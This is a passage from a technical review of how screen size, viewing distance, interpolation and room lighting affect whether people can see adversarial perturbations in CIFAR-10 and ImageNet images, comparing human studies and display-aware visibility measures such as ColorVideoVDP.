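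A perturbation that uses the whole 8/255 budget on every value has an L2 norm of 1.7, between the rows for 1 and 2.5. At both of those norms, people recognised the objects as well as in the clean images. By the estimates above, pixel noise with a norm of 1.7 should still be easy to see on this display. Borji measured how much noise it takes to make the objects unrecognisable to people, which is far more than it takes for them to see the noise.

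The display may also have affected the result. Borji used a second network, a VGG-11, as a stand-in for human recognition. At the largest size, it still labelled 48.5% of images correctly, compared with 8% for people. The network received the 32 by 32 pixel values, while people saw sharp-edged coloured squares. Blocky pictures become easier to recognise when the viewer squints or the software blurs them, so smoothing might have raised the human scores. Nobody in the pilot saw smoothed versions of the same images, so the size of this effect is unknown. The "cannot tell" button also accounts for some of the gap, since people who pressed it gave up a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly.

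The best-known human labels for CIFAR-10 come from images that were smoothed when enlarged. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements on the 10,000 test images, about 51 per image, through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. These form the dataset CIFAR-10H. The paper's description of the images gives their size as 32 by 32 and omits the enlargement. A later paper on the same judgements, *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, reports that participants saw the images at 160 by 160 pixels, enlarged with the "bicubic" function of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. On the 38-ppd monitor, the enlarged image is 4.2 degrees across, with the finest stripes at 3.8 cpd.

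Participants in CIFAR-10H chose the standard label 95% of the time on average, compared with 85% for clean images in Borji's pilot. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the hard-edged squares. The CIFAR-10H participants had to pass a practice round and had no "cannot tell" button, and Borji's 85% comes from 40 judgements, with a confidence interval from 72% to 95%.

Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked 248 people how confident they were in their labels for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, mostly ones on which the CIFAR-10H participants had disagreed. They wrote that they were copying the CIFAR-10H procedure, and they also enlarged the images to 160 by 160, but they used Lanczos interpolation, a different smoothing method that also has negative weights. The two methods give similar pictures, so the mismatch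 probably had little effect on the labels. The difference could matter more for a perturbation near the detection threshold, because each method weakens fine noise by a different amount. Collins and colleagues note that enlarging makes such small images less ambiguous, which they accepted to match the earlier work.

Papers that reuse the CIFAR-10H labels often don't mention the enlargement. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (September 2026) compares classifiers' uncertainty with human disagreement and describes CIFAR-10H as identical to CIFAR-10 except for its extra labels. The image files are identical, but the people who labelled them saw bicubic copies with 25 times as many pixels. In the reverse case, a person sees a large photograph and the model receives a reduced copy, so an attacker can hide a pattern that appears only after the reduction.

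None of the images in CIFAR-10H were adversarial. The study closest to the usual benchmark is *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The team trained a classifier that correctly labelled 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255, the best known result at the time. Three team members labelled the 2,629 attacked images that fooled it, then the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

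The human raters were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters named its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most raters made the same mistake as the classifier, for example seeing a dog in an image labeled "horse". The perturbations in these images changed what people thought they saw, although the paper's opening describes the perturbations as imperceptible.

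The raters worked through a web page in batches of 100, at home or in the office, over several days. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the buttons and instructions but not the displayed image size, the interpolation or the raters' screens. This matters for one of their main conclusions, that human accuracy on the benchmark levels off at around 90%. They reach that figure by assuming that people would correctly label every image the classifier got right, and using the raters' average score, about 64%, for the rest. If larger or smoother pictures are easier to recognise, as Collins and colleagues suggest, the same people might score higher on a different page.

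The display probably matters less for attacks on a robust classifier than for random noise, because such attacks tend to change outlines and textures. Bartoldson and colleagues describe attacked images that acquired features of birds, deer or dogs. These features are several image pixels wide. A pattern that repeats every eight image pixels has a frequency of 4.7 cycles per degree when each image pixel fills one monitor pixel, and 0.6 after an eightfold enlargement. At 13% contrast, a viewer should see it in both cases, and bilinear smoothing would weaken it only a little. The raters could probably see the changes that misled them, whatever size the images were shown at.

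## What did human studies report about their displays, and can their results be compared?

Bartoldson and colleagues do not report the size at which their raters saw the attacked CIFAR-10 images. Most studies that show people adversarial versions of larger photographs do not report it either. Two of these studies brought participants to a laboratory and named the monitor. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* tested whether attacks on classifiers also mislead people who see a picture only briefly, and *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* collected ratings of how visible different attacks are.

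Four other studies recruited people online, and they used their own screens. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured how strong a perturbation must be before people notice it. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) asked people whether two pictures were the same. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* includes a survey in which people tried to spot perturbed photographs of birds. In *Scooter*, a kit for running such studies, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had people rate whether a picture looked modified.

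The first table lists the viewing conditions and the second lists the tasks and results.

| Study | Screen | Distance | Displayed size | Interpolation | Room light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* | ViewSonic XG2530 | 61 cm | 15.24 cm (14.2°) | not stated | dimmed |
| *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* | 27-inch Dell U2717D | about 7 picture heights | 299 image pixels; size on screen not stated | not stated | controlled |
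| Sen and colleagues | own desktop, laptop or tablet | not stated | 299 image pixels; size on screen not stated | not stated | not stated |
| *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* | participants' own | not stated | 224 image pixels; size on screen not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | participants' own | not in main text | not in main text | not in main text | not in main text |
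| Fazlija and colleagues | participants' own | not in protocol | not in protocol | not in protocol | not in protocol |

| Study | Viewers | Task | Budget in code values | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* | 38 | choose between two classes after a glimpse | 32 and 40 | attacks changed people's answers |
| *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* | 18 | rate the attacked image beside the original | five strengths for each of six attacks | L∞ predicted the ratings worst of 18 measures |
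| Sen and colleagues | 42 | raise the perturbation until it shows | set by the viewer | fast gradient sign noise on a panda showed at 4 |
| *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* | 330 | say whether a single image is perturbed | 1, 2, 4 and 8 | over 80% detected at 8 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | about 14,000 judgements | same or different, one after the other | three strengths for each of seven attacks | a neural-network distance tracked the answers |
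| Fazlija and colleagues | 346 | rate a single image from "modified" to "real" | none | people noticed all six attacks |

Neither laboratory study gives the monitor's brightness or transfer function.

### A glimpse from 61 centimetres

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, participants sat in a fixed chair and saw each ImageNet photograph for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed, which cut short their processing of the picture. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

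The researchers used a perturbation of 32 code values for most images, eight times the usual ImageNet limit. They wanted noise that people could notice on the screen but that would not change what the picture showed to someone with unlimited time. To leave room for the noise, they first compressed every photograph into code values 40 to 215. This also reduced the photograph's contrast, which weakened the texture that might have hidden the noise.

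People made more mistakes on attacked images than on clean ones, including 29 of the 35 participants in the sessions with cats and dogs. To test whether any noise would have this effect, the researchers also showed images with the same perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped noise is equally strong and almost as fine, and it should be about equally visible on any screen. Still, 22 of the 35 did worse with the unflipped version.

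In another condition, neither answer was right. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed by 40 code values towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the class the attacker intended more than half the time in all three groups of images.

The attack included a model of where the viewer sat. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, so a pattern that relies on fine detail near the edge of the picture would fool a classifier and have no effect on a person. The researchers therefore put a blurring step in front of each of the ten classifiers they attacked. For a point at distance c from the centre of the picture, the first two steps are

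θ = arctan(c / d)

r = min(α·θ, β)

where d is the viewing distance, θ is how far the point lies from the centre of gaze, and r is the smallest separation that the eye can resolve there. The constants α and β come from measurements of the macaque visual system. The program converts r into a width on the screen, then into image pixels, and removes any detail finer than that.

At the centre θ is zero, so the formula applies no blur there. The conversion to a width on the screen should also multiply by d, but the printed equation leaves d out. This may be only a misprint, but if the program also left it out, it blurred the images about 1.6 times too broadly for a viewer at 61 cm.

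An attack built with this blurring step suits one displayed size and one viewing distance. Someone who viewed the same files from two metres would lose more detail than the step removes. The researchers compared one cat picture attacked with and without the step and thought the version without it looked less like a dog, but they did not test this on participants.

We can also estimate how coarse the noise was. The XG2530 is a 24.5-inch monitor with 1920 by 1080 pixels, so from 61 cm it shows 38 screen pixels per degree, and the 15.24 cm picture is about 540 screen pixels across. The classifiers typically take images 299 pixels wide. If the photographs were that size, the software enlarged them 1.8 times, leaving 21 image pixels per degree. The finest stripes would then be at 10.5 cpd and, at ±32 around mid-grey, have a contrast of about 50%. By Ashraf and colleagues' line, a person with time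 to look needs about 2% contrast to see them, so the perturbation was far above the detection threshold, as the researchers intended.

They also noted informally that the attacks seemed to exploit dark regions, where they say a small perturbation can look larger. The sRGB curve gives this some support. In a dim room, raising a patch from code value 40, the darkest in their images, to 72 roughly triples its light, while the same 32-value step from 128 raises it by 63%. Under Weber's law, the dark step would be about three times as far above threshold as the mid-grey step, but under the square-root rule the two would be about equally visible. A bright room would weaken the effect.

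### Seven times the height of which picture?

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* tested 360 images, made by applying six attacks at five strengths each to 12 ImageNet photographs. The researchers cropped the photographs to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the network they attacked, to avoid resampling them. Eighteen people with normal colour vision and acuity rated each attacked image from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). They saw the original on the left of the screen and the attacked version on the right, and knew which was which.

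The test room had controlled lighting and mid-grey walls, following BT.500, the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation for judging television pictures. The viewing distance was about seven times the picture height. We can't calculate the pixels per degree from this, because "picture" could mean the 299-pixel photograph or the whole screen.

If "picture" means the photograph, the viewer sits 7 × 299 = 2,093 pixel widths away. One degree of visual angle covers 1/57.3 of that distance, or about 37 pixels, whatever the pixel size. If "picture" means the screen, the number of pixels per degree depends on how many rows of pixels the screen has. The paper calls the Dell U2717D "full HD", which would mean 1,080 rows, but Dell sold that model with 1,440 rows (2560 by 1440 pixels).

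| Meaning of "picture" | Distance | Pixels per degree | Finest stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph | 49 cm (65 cm if full HD) | 37 | 18 cpd |
| The screen, 1,080 rows | 2.35 m | 132 | 66 cpd |
| The screen, 1,440 rows | 2.35 m | 176 | 88 cpd |

At 37 pixels per degree (ppd), viewers could see pixel-level stripes with a contrast of about 5%, or roughly ±3 code values around mid-grey. At 132 ppd or more, almost nobody could resolve the stripes at any contrast, and only the coarser parts of the noise would be visible, so the ratings would mean something quite different. The 37 ppd figure seems more likely, since 49 cm is an ordinary desk distance and the photograph would be less than 2.5 degrees wide from 2.35 metres.

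If the researchers did run a 1,440-row panel at 1920 by 1080, the monitor enlarged every pixel by a third and blended neighbouring ones, which would have weakened the finest noise in the images that participants rated.

The attack strengths are also ambiguous. The weakest fast gradient sign attack used ε = 0.002, with no scale given. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.51 code values, which an 8-bit screen rounds up to 1. On the −1 to 1 scale common for this network, it is 0.26, which rounds to 0, so the observers would have compared two identical pictures. The study included no deliberately identical pairs, so it did not measure how often people rated an unchanged picture as impaired.

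The researchers mainly used the data to check which numerical measures agree with the ratings. They compared the three usual norms and 15 measures of image quality. MAD (Most Apparent Distortion) had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.98. The L2 norm reached 0.91, and L∞ came last at 0.52. Everyone rated the images under the same conditions, so this comparison holds for that room whatever the viewing distance was. L∞ probably did poorly in part because some attacks concentrate their changes in a few pixels, which gives them a large L∞ norm even when the picture looks almost unchanged.

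### Birds shown one at a time

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* reports a survey of 330 people recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each participant saw 50 photographs from CUB-200-2011, a dataset covering 200 bird species, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. For each photograph, they said whether it had been perturbed, without seeing the original for comparison. Beforehand, they saw a clean image beside one perturbed at 8/255, then a clean image beside one perturbed at 1/255.

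People almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They detected those with a budget of 4/255 more than half the time and those with a budget of 8/255 more than 80% of the time. A bar chart shows how often people wrongly called clean images perturbed, but the number isn't in the text.

This false alarm rate matters a lot because 40 of the 50 images were perturbed. Someone who answered "perturbed" every time would have detected 100% of the perturbed images at every budget and been right on 80% of the trials. Vision researchers usually combine the detection and false alarm rates into a score called d′ (d-prime), which converts each rate to a position on a bell curve and takes the difference. A detection rate of 80% gives a d′ of 2.1 if people also flag 10% of clean images, but only 0.8 if they flag half of them.

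Participants could also compare versions of the same bird if they remembered an earlier one, because the 50 photographs consisted of ten birds in five versions each, one clean and four perturbed. Someone checking incoming images would rarely be able to do this.

The researchers do not report controlling the displayed size. Their results fit an ordinary monitor at 37 or 38 ppd, where the threshold for the finest stripes is about ±3 code values. That threshold lies between the budgets people missed and the budget they detected more often than not. The match could be a coincidence, because participants' screens varied and feathers and foliage in the photographs hide noise.

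The researchers conclude that small perturbation budgets are more dangerous, because even untrained operators could spot the cause of most failures at 8/255. The survey supports the claim about operators only for people who are looking for noise and have just seen an example of it. An operator trying to identify the bird might not notice the noise.

### Raising the noise until it shows

Sen and colleagues set out to test the idea behind a budget. Attack papers usually measure a perturbation by a p-norm, which raises the size of each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. The L2 norm has p = 2, and L∞ is the limit as p grows without bound. The weakest claim that would justify such a measure is that one value of p works for every photograph, even if each photograph x₀ has its own threshold r(x₀):

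- a typical observer sees no difference between x and x₀ if ‖x − x₀‖ₚ < r(x₀)
- the observer notices a difference if ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≥ r(x₀)

This allows a picture of a clear sky to have a much lower threshold than a picture of gravel, but it still implies that all just-noticeable changes to any one picture have the same norm.

The researchers hired 68 experienced Mechanical Turk workers and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Each worker started from a clean photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation in steps, stopping when the picture became just noticeably different. They could go back to the clean image at any time. The workers never learned what kind of change to expect or how strong it was.

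Some of the perturbations changed a fixed number of values, s, by the same amount, a, which gives a p-norm of a·s^(1/p). If a p-norm determined visibility, two perturbations with the same s would become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is, so Sen and colleagues could test every p at once. In the cat image, they changed 288 red values, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. The median worker noticed the scattered changes at 62 code values and the grouped ones at 37.

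In the panda image, changes to the red values of 288 scattered pixels became noticeable at 57.5 code values, while changes to the red, green and blue values of 96 pixels, also 288 values in total, became noticeable at 31. This is partly because changing all three channels alters a grey pixel's luminance almost five times as much as changing red alone.

The third test checked whether changing more values ever makes a perturbation harder to notice at the same a, which should not happen under any p-norm. Workers noticed a change to a central square of the panda, 101 pixels wide, at a median of 6 code values, but they needed 9.5 when every pixel changed. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made the change easier to notice. All three results were statistically significant, so no p-norm can be exactly right, even with a separate threshold for each photograph.

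*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (2020), a later version of the study by Sen, Zhu and colleagues, compares these thresholds with the common budget of 8/255. On the panda, workers noticed noise from the fast gradient sign method at only 4 code values. On the cat, they did not notice a change to a central box of 8 by 12 pixels until it reached 35 code values, although the classifier began to label the cat a lynx at 20. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows some noise that people can see and excludes some effective attacks that they do not notice.

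Workers could only give thresholds for gradient-sign noise in whole code values. Each key press strengthened the noise by about a quarter of a code value, but the program rounded the image before showing it. The picture would have stayed the same for about four presses, after which nearly every value jumped by one. That jump across the whole picture may have been easier to spot than a smooth increase.

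Sen and colleagues excluded phones but did not record viewing distance or the size of the images on screen. They advise readers to zoom in on the figures to replicate what participants saw, which suggests that participants saw the images larger than they appear in the paper.

### Same or different, real or modified

Laidlaw and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers pairs of images and asked whether the two were the same or different. In most pairs, one image was a clean ImageNet photograph and the other an attacked copy, in random order. Each image appeared for one second, with a blank screen between them for a quarter of a second, which kept the changed pixels from flickering.

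Laidlaw and colleagues included pairs of identical images, and people called only 4.1% of them different, so the rates for attacked pairs need little correction for false alarms. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each, and compared the share of "different" answers with several numerical distances. The best match was LPIPS, which runs both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses. With the standard network AlexNet, its correlation with people's answers across the attacks was 0.94. L2 distance did worse than LPIPS even when LPIPS used an untrained network.

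They made each attack against a classifier that had been trained to resist it. As with Bartoldson and colleagues' images, the display probably matters less for such attacks than for fine noise. This is another reason not to compare these results with Sen and colleagues' thresholds for gradient-sign noise, which came from an ordinary network.

Fazlija and colleagues studied attacks with no limit on how much they could change an image. Three of the six attacks recolour parts of a photograph, and three use image-generating models to alter it. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 attacked photographs, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and rarely saw two versions of the same picture.

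For the recolouring attacks, real photographs averaged between 0.9 and 1.0, while attacked ones averaged between −1.1 and −1.7. The comparison needs both averages because people were somewhat suspicious of real photographs too. Fazlija and colleagues count an attack as imperceptible only if a statistical test shows that the two averages are within 0.2 points of each other. Failing to find a difference is not enough, since small studies often miss real differences. None of the six attacks met this standard.

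The colour-vision check that Fazlija and colleagues used may have caught problems with screens as well as with eyes. Participants had to read five test plates correctly to continue. Over the six experiments, 104 of the roughly 620 people who began the study (17%) failed, although Prolific had already screened out anyone who reported being colour-blind. Only about 8% of men and under 1% of women have the common red-green deficiency. Fazlija and colleagues attribute the failures to people misreporting their colour vision. Careless answers could also account for many of them, as could a night mode or a poor display that altered the colours of the plates. The check didn't record which screens people used, so the failures caused by screens can't be identified.

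### Claims made by eye

Most claims about visibility in papers on adversarial attacks are not based on experiments. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms to limit the size of the perturbation. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception. Half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

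Researchers who run careful experiments also make untested claims about visibility. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* states, without testing this, that people could notice noise of 32 code values on the screen, which is almost certainly true. The researchers also looked at one cat picture, attacked at strengths from 8 to 40 code values, and judged that it already looked more like a dog at 8. Readers see that picture on screens and at sizes the researchers didn't choose.

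The same paper calls the noise on Goodfellow and colleagues' panda imperceptible because it is smaller than 1/255 of the range, too small for an ordinary 8-bit file to store. This argument would apply on every screen because it is about the file. But the change was probably about one code value, which a file can store and a screen can show. People would probably still miss it, since Sen and colleagues' workers needed a change of 4 code values to notice one in a picture of a panda.

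*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* opens with a polar bear that the network labels "dishwasher" after an attack, and describes the original and attacked pictures as indistinguishable to a human. The pictures appear in one narrow column of a PDF, so the reader's software is likely to shrink them and average away some of the noise. Bu and colleagues made a similar claim for changes of up to 20 code values, five times the level at which Sen and colleagues' workers noticed noise on the panda. The kinds of noise differ, so both could be right for the pictures and screens they used.

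### Is it the task or the display?

The studies differ in both task and display, so either could explain a difference between two of their results. For noise as fine as the pixels, the display alone could have a large effect. By Ashraf and colleagues' line, the weakest visible stripes are about ±1 code value for someone 30 cm from the 24-inch monitor and ±7 for someone at the 56-ppd laptop with no scaling.

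The threshold of 4 that Sen and colleagues found for gradient-sign noise is inside that range, as is the bird survey's transition from missing the noise to detecting it. One would expect Sen and colleagues' workers to do better, because they could return to the clean picture at any time. The two studies show no such advantage, but a small difference in typical screen size or viewing distance could have hidden it.

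Exposure time has a clearer effect, although this comparison is also confounded. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* includes a picture of a spider that people often took for a snake when they saw it briefly in the laboratory. To test longer viewing, the researchers emailed the picture to 13 survey participants, who presumably opened it on their own screens, at whatever size their software chose. They therefore had a different display as well as more time. The effect of viewing time is probably too large for the change of display to explain, but its size can't be determined from the survey.

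Borji's participants only had to name the object. That task alone can explain why they tolerated far more noise than people notice in these studies.

Comparisons within a study are safer, because the same people judged different perturbations on the same screens. Three of the studies found that pixel norms predict visibility poorly, though they used different tasks and displays. L∞ came last in the laboratory ratings. In Sen and colleagues' data, the L∞ norm of a just noticeable change to the same photograph varied by a factor of about 14 between kinds of perturbation. A perfect measure would give a factor of 1. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same weakness in L2.

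The two studies' results differ for SSIM, a common measure of image similarity that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. SSIM had a correlation of 0.94 with the laboratory ratings, but in Sen and colleagues' data, the SSIM distance of just noticeable changes varied by a factor of more than 10,000. This difference probably comes from the image changes tested and the statistics used, rather than from the task or the display. The laboratory study used only real attacks, most of which spread noise over the whole picture, while Sen and colleagues included changes to a single pixel, which barely affect the SSIM of the whole image. A ratio of largest to smallest is also much more sensitive to such extremes than a correlation is.

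Even a ranking within one study can depend on the screen. On the panda image, Sen and colleagues' workers noticed gradient-sign noise at 4 code values and the 101-pixel square at 6. If they had all used the 56-ppd laptop instead of the 38-ppd monitor, the finest part of the noise would have needed about 2.4 times the contrast, while the square, still nearly two degrees wide, would have been about as easy to see as before. The noise has coarser parts too, so its threshold would have risen by a factor of less than 2.4, but a factor of just over 1.5 would be enough for workers to notice the square at a lower amplitude than the noise.

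## Can a model of the display and the eye predict visibility?

Sen and colleagues would have to test their workers again to find out whether the square or the gradient-sign noise becomes visible first on another screen. Nobody can do that for every combination of screen, room and distance, so engineers who design displays or compress video often calculate visibility instead. They use programs called visual difference predictors, which take a clean image, an altered copy and a description of the screen, and estimate how noticeable the difference would be to a typical viewer. ColorVideoVDP is a recent one that covers colour as well as brightness.

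### From two images to one score

For a still image, ColorVideoVDP works in six steps:

1. Convert both images to light, using the display equation with the screen's white, black and transfer function and the reflected room light. The screen's size and the viewing distance give the pixels per degree.
2. Split each image into three channels, one for light and dark, one for red against green, and one for yellow against violet.
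3. Split each channel into bands of different fineness, by blurring the image repeatedly and keeping what each blur removes. Dividing by the local average luminance turns each band into contrast.
4. Multiply each contrast by the eye's sensitivity at that fineness, colour and luminance. A result of 1 is a pattern at the detection threshold.
5. Subtract the clean image's values from the altered image's, and reduce the difference where the picture's own texture would hide it.
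6. Combine the differences into one number and convert it to a score.

The sensitivities in step 4 come from a contrast sensitivity function that the developers fitted to 19 sets of measurements. For step 5, Mantiuk and colleagues use

D = |T − R|^2.264 / (1 + M)

where T and R are the contrasts of the altered and clean images at one point in one band, in multiples of the threshold. M is the masking signal. It depends on the smaller of T and R in each channel, averaged over a small neighbourhood. In a clear sky R is close to zero, so M is too, and the difference counts in full. In gravel, M might be 3, and the same difference would count for a quarter as much.

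On the office monitor, the contrast of one-pixel stripes at 8/255 was about 2.6 times the threshold in the ImageNet picture and 14 times the threshold in the enlarged CIFAR-10 picture. On a plain patch, the formula converts these ratios to D values of about 9 and 390. A further formula, which keeps every D below 367, reduces the larger value to about 190.

Step 6 first takes the root-mean-square of D over all the pixels in a band. It then combines bands and channels by adding fourth powers and taking the fourth root, so the most visible band dominates. The score is

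Q = 10 − 0.044 · P^0.93

where P is the combined difference after multiplication by a constant for still images, 0.578. The scale is the one from the television study by Hammou and colleagues, with 10 for identical images and 9 for roughly the onset of perceptible distortion. At a score of 9, about 75% of people would pick the clean version, but that figure includes lucky guesses. As Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, explain for a similar scale, it corresponds to a 50% chance that a typical observer notices the difference. Hammou and colleagues accepted compressed videos as references only if ColorVideoVDP scored them above 9.5, and then checked them by eye.

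A score of 9 is a much looser standard than the detection threshold in step 4. With the published constants, a pattern of even strength that covers a plain image and falls within a single band lowers the score by only about 0.02 at the threshold contrast. It needs about six times that contrast to lower the score by a full point. The difference is somewhat smaller for real noise, which spreads over several bands. Still, someone searching a plain area for noise could probably find it in an image that scores well above 9.

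### Which measures take a description of the screen?

Most of the measures in papers on adversarial attacks have no input for the screen at all.

| Measure | Inputs besides the two images |
|---|---|
| L∞ norm, SSIM, LPIPS | none |
| FLIP | viewing distance, and screen width in metres and in pixels |
| HDR-VDP-3 | pixels per degree; the images must already be in units of light, which brings in the screen's brightness and the room |
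| ColorVideoVDP | screen size, resolution, viewing distance, white and black levels, transfer function, colour range, room light and reflectivity |

FLIP estimates the differences a person would see when switching back and forth between two images. It accounts for viewing distance but not screen brightness.

HDR-VDP-3, from some of the same researchers as ColorVideoVDP, ignores colour differences, so it would miss much of the coloured speckle that gradient-sign attacks produce. But unlike ColorVideoVDP, it models the scattering of light inside the eye, which can hide noise in a shadow next to a bright window. It can also account for the viewer's age.

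HDR-VDP-3 has several settings that predict different things (Mantiuk, Hammou and Hanji, 2023, *HDR-VDP-3*). "Quality" gives a score out of 10, like ColorVideoVDP's. "Side-by-side" maps the share of people likely to notice a difference in each part of the picture, and "flicker" does the same for two images that swap every half second. "Detection" gives a single probability that a viewer notices any difference. The developers calibrated "detection" on simple patterns such as gratings and discs, and expect it to be less accurate on complex images.

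A measure that takes no display inputs can still depend on viewing conditions. Researchers usually convert a measure such as SSIM into a prediction of human ratings by fitting a curve to ratings from an experiment. *Full-Reference Calibration-Free Image Quality Assessment* (Di Claudio, Giannitrapani and Jacovitti, 2022) points out that the fitted constants change with the display's contrast, the room light and, most of all, the viewing distance, yet the usual curve has no term for distance. LPIPS has a similar problem. Its developers set its weights using people's judgements of image similarity, so those people's screens and viewing distances influenced the weights in ways a user cannot adjust for.

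### The screen in the default settings

A visual difference predictor run on its default settings predicts visibility for a particular screen. *Collaborative Texture Filtering* (Akenine-Möller, Ebelin and colleagues, 2025), a computer graphics paper, used ColorVideoVDP with its default display and lists the settings. The table compares these settings with those of the office monitor from the earlier calculations.

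| | ColorVideoVDP default ("standard_4k") | 24-inch office monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Screen width | 66.4 cm, 3,840 pixels | 53.1 cm, 1,920 pixels |
| Viewing distance | 74.7 cm | 60 cm |
| Pixels per degree | 75.4 | 38 |
| White and black | 200 and 0.2 cd/m² | 200 and 0.2 cd/m² |
| Reflected room light | 0.40 cd/m² | 1.59 cd/m² |

The default screen is as bright as the office monitor but has twice as many pixels per degree. By Ashraf and colleagues' line, one-pixel stripes need about 33% contrast to be visible on the default screen, compared with 5% on the office monitor. Stripes at 8/255 have about 13% contrast. A researcher who runs an ImageNet crop through the default settings could therefore conclude that the finest noise is invisible, although someone at an ordinary office monitor would see it.

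The defaults are even less suitable for CIFAR-10 images. If the user doesn't enlarge the 32-by-32 image, the program treats it as 5.5 mm wide and spanning 0.42 degrees.

Akenine-Möller and colleagues also gave FLIP the same viewing distance and screen width. Comparisons of several measures do not always match these settings. Mohammadi and colleagues tested many measures on compressed photographs. They list a "standard Full HD" display for ColorVideoVDP and 64.27 pixels per degree for HDR-VDP-3, but only the averaging method for FLIP, with no viewing distance.

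### Can these measures predict the effect of distance and brightness?

Hammou and colleagues used their television experiment to test 35 image and video quality measures. They measured the light their televisions gave off for 1,000 colours, so that the input to each measure would match what viewers had seen. They then adapted the measures that lacked inputs for brightness or distance.

For brightness, they converted luminance to a scale called PU21, on which equal steps are about equally visible. Measures designed for ordinary pixel values can work with these numbers. For distance, they resized the video by a factor of

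z = 60 / ppd

on the assumption that such measures work best at 60 pixels per degree. The near television had about 60, so its video stayed the same size. The far one had about 120, so they shrank its video to half the width and height.

Resizing significantly improved most of the measures. It could not help FSIMc, VSI or MDSI, because they shrink every frame to a fixed size internally, which undoes the adjustment. The brightness correction did not significantly change most measures, but it made two that use neural networks, AHIQ and a version of LPIPS, significantly worse. Hammou and colleagues could not explain why. Brightness had only a small effect on their viewers, so there was little for any correction to improve.

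With both corrections, the measures that best matched viewers' rankings of the videos included VMAF, Netflix's video quality measure, and HaarPSI, which compares fine detail in the two images. ColorVideoVDP was statistically indistinguishable from most of this group, but not from VMAF. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS did very poorly.

A measure can rank compressed videos well and still miss the effect of viewing distance. Hammou and colleagues therefore subtracted each distorted video's human score at the near distance from its score at the far distance, and checked how well each measure predicted the difference. They report the prediction error as a reduced chi-square, where a value of 1 means the errors are no larger than the noise in the human scores.

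| Change in viewing condition | Measures with built-in display models | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2.67 to 3.51 for HDR-VDP-3, ColorVideoVDP, FovVideoVDP and an HDR version of FLIP | VMAF, HaarPSI and four others did well after resizing; DSS, FUNQUE and IW-SSIM did not, although they ranked the videos well |
| Brightness | 1.37 to 2.47 for the same four | low errors for most |

On average, measures with built-in models had lower errors on distance than the resized ones, but none of the four reached 1. Mantiuk worked on both ColorVideoVDP and this comparison, and the researchers used ColorVideoVDP to choose the compression levels. They found no sign of a substantial bias in favour of ColorVideoVDP but could not exclude a small one.

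The resizing method is poorly suited to CIFAR-10. Hammou and colleagues do not expect it to work reliably for low-frequency distortions or at shorter distances, where z is greater than 1 and the image must be enlarged. A CIFAR-10 image enlarged eightfold on the office monitor has 4.7 image pixels per degree, so z would be about 13. An ImageNet crop shown pixel for pixel would also need enlarging, with a z of 1.6. For both images, a program with a built-in display model is the better choice.

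### A procedure for two images on three screens

The table describes three hypothetical viewers, who each see a CIFAR-10 photograph, a 224-by-224 ImageNet crop, and a copy of each attacked at 8/255. The images appear on a web page that turns smoothing off and draws the CIFAR-10 images 256 CSS pixels wide and the ImageNet crops 224. The monitor and laptop use one screen pixel per CSS pixel, and the phone uses three in each direction.

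| | Monitor, office | Laptop, dark room | Phone, bright room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing distance | 60 cm | 50 cm | 30 cm |
| Screen pixels per degree | 38 | 56 | 95 |
| White and black (cd/m²) | 200 and 0.2 | 50 and 0.05 | 500 and 0 |
| Room light and reflectivity | 500 lux, 1% | none | 1,000 lux, 2% |
| Reflected light (cd/m²) | 1.59 | 0 | 6.37 |
| CIFAR-10 width in screen pixels | 256 | 256 | 768 |
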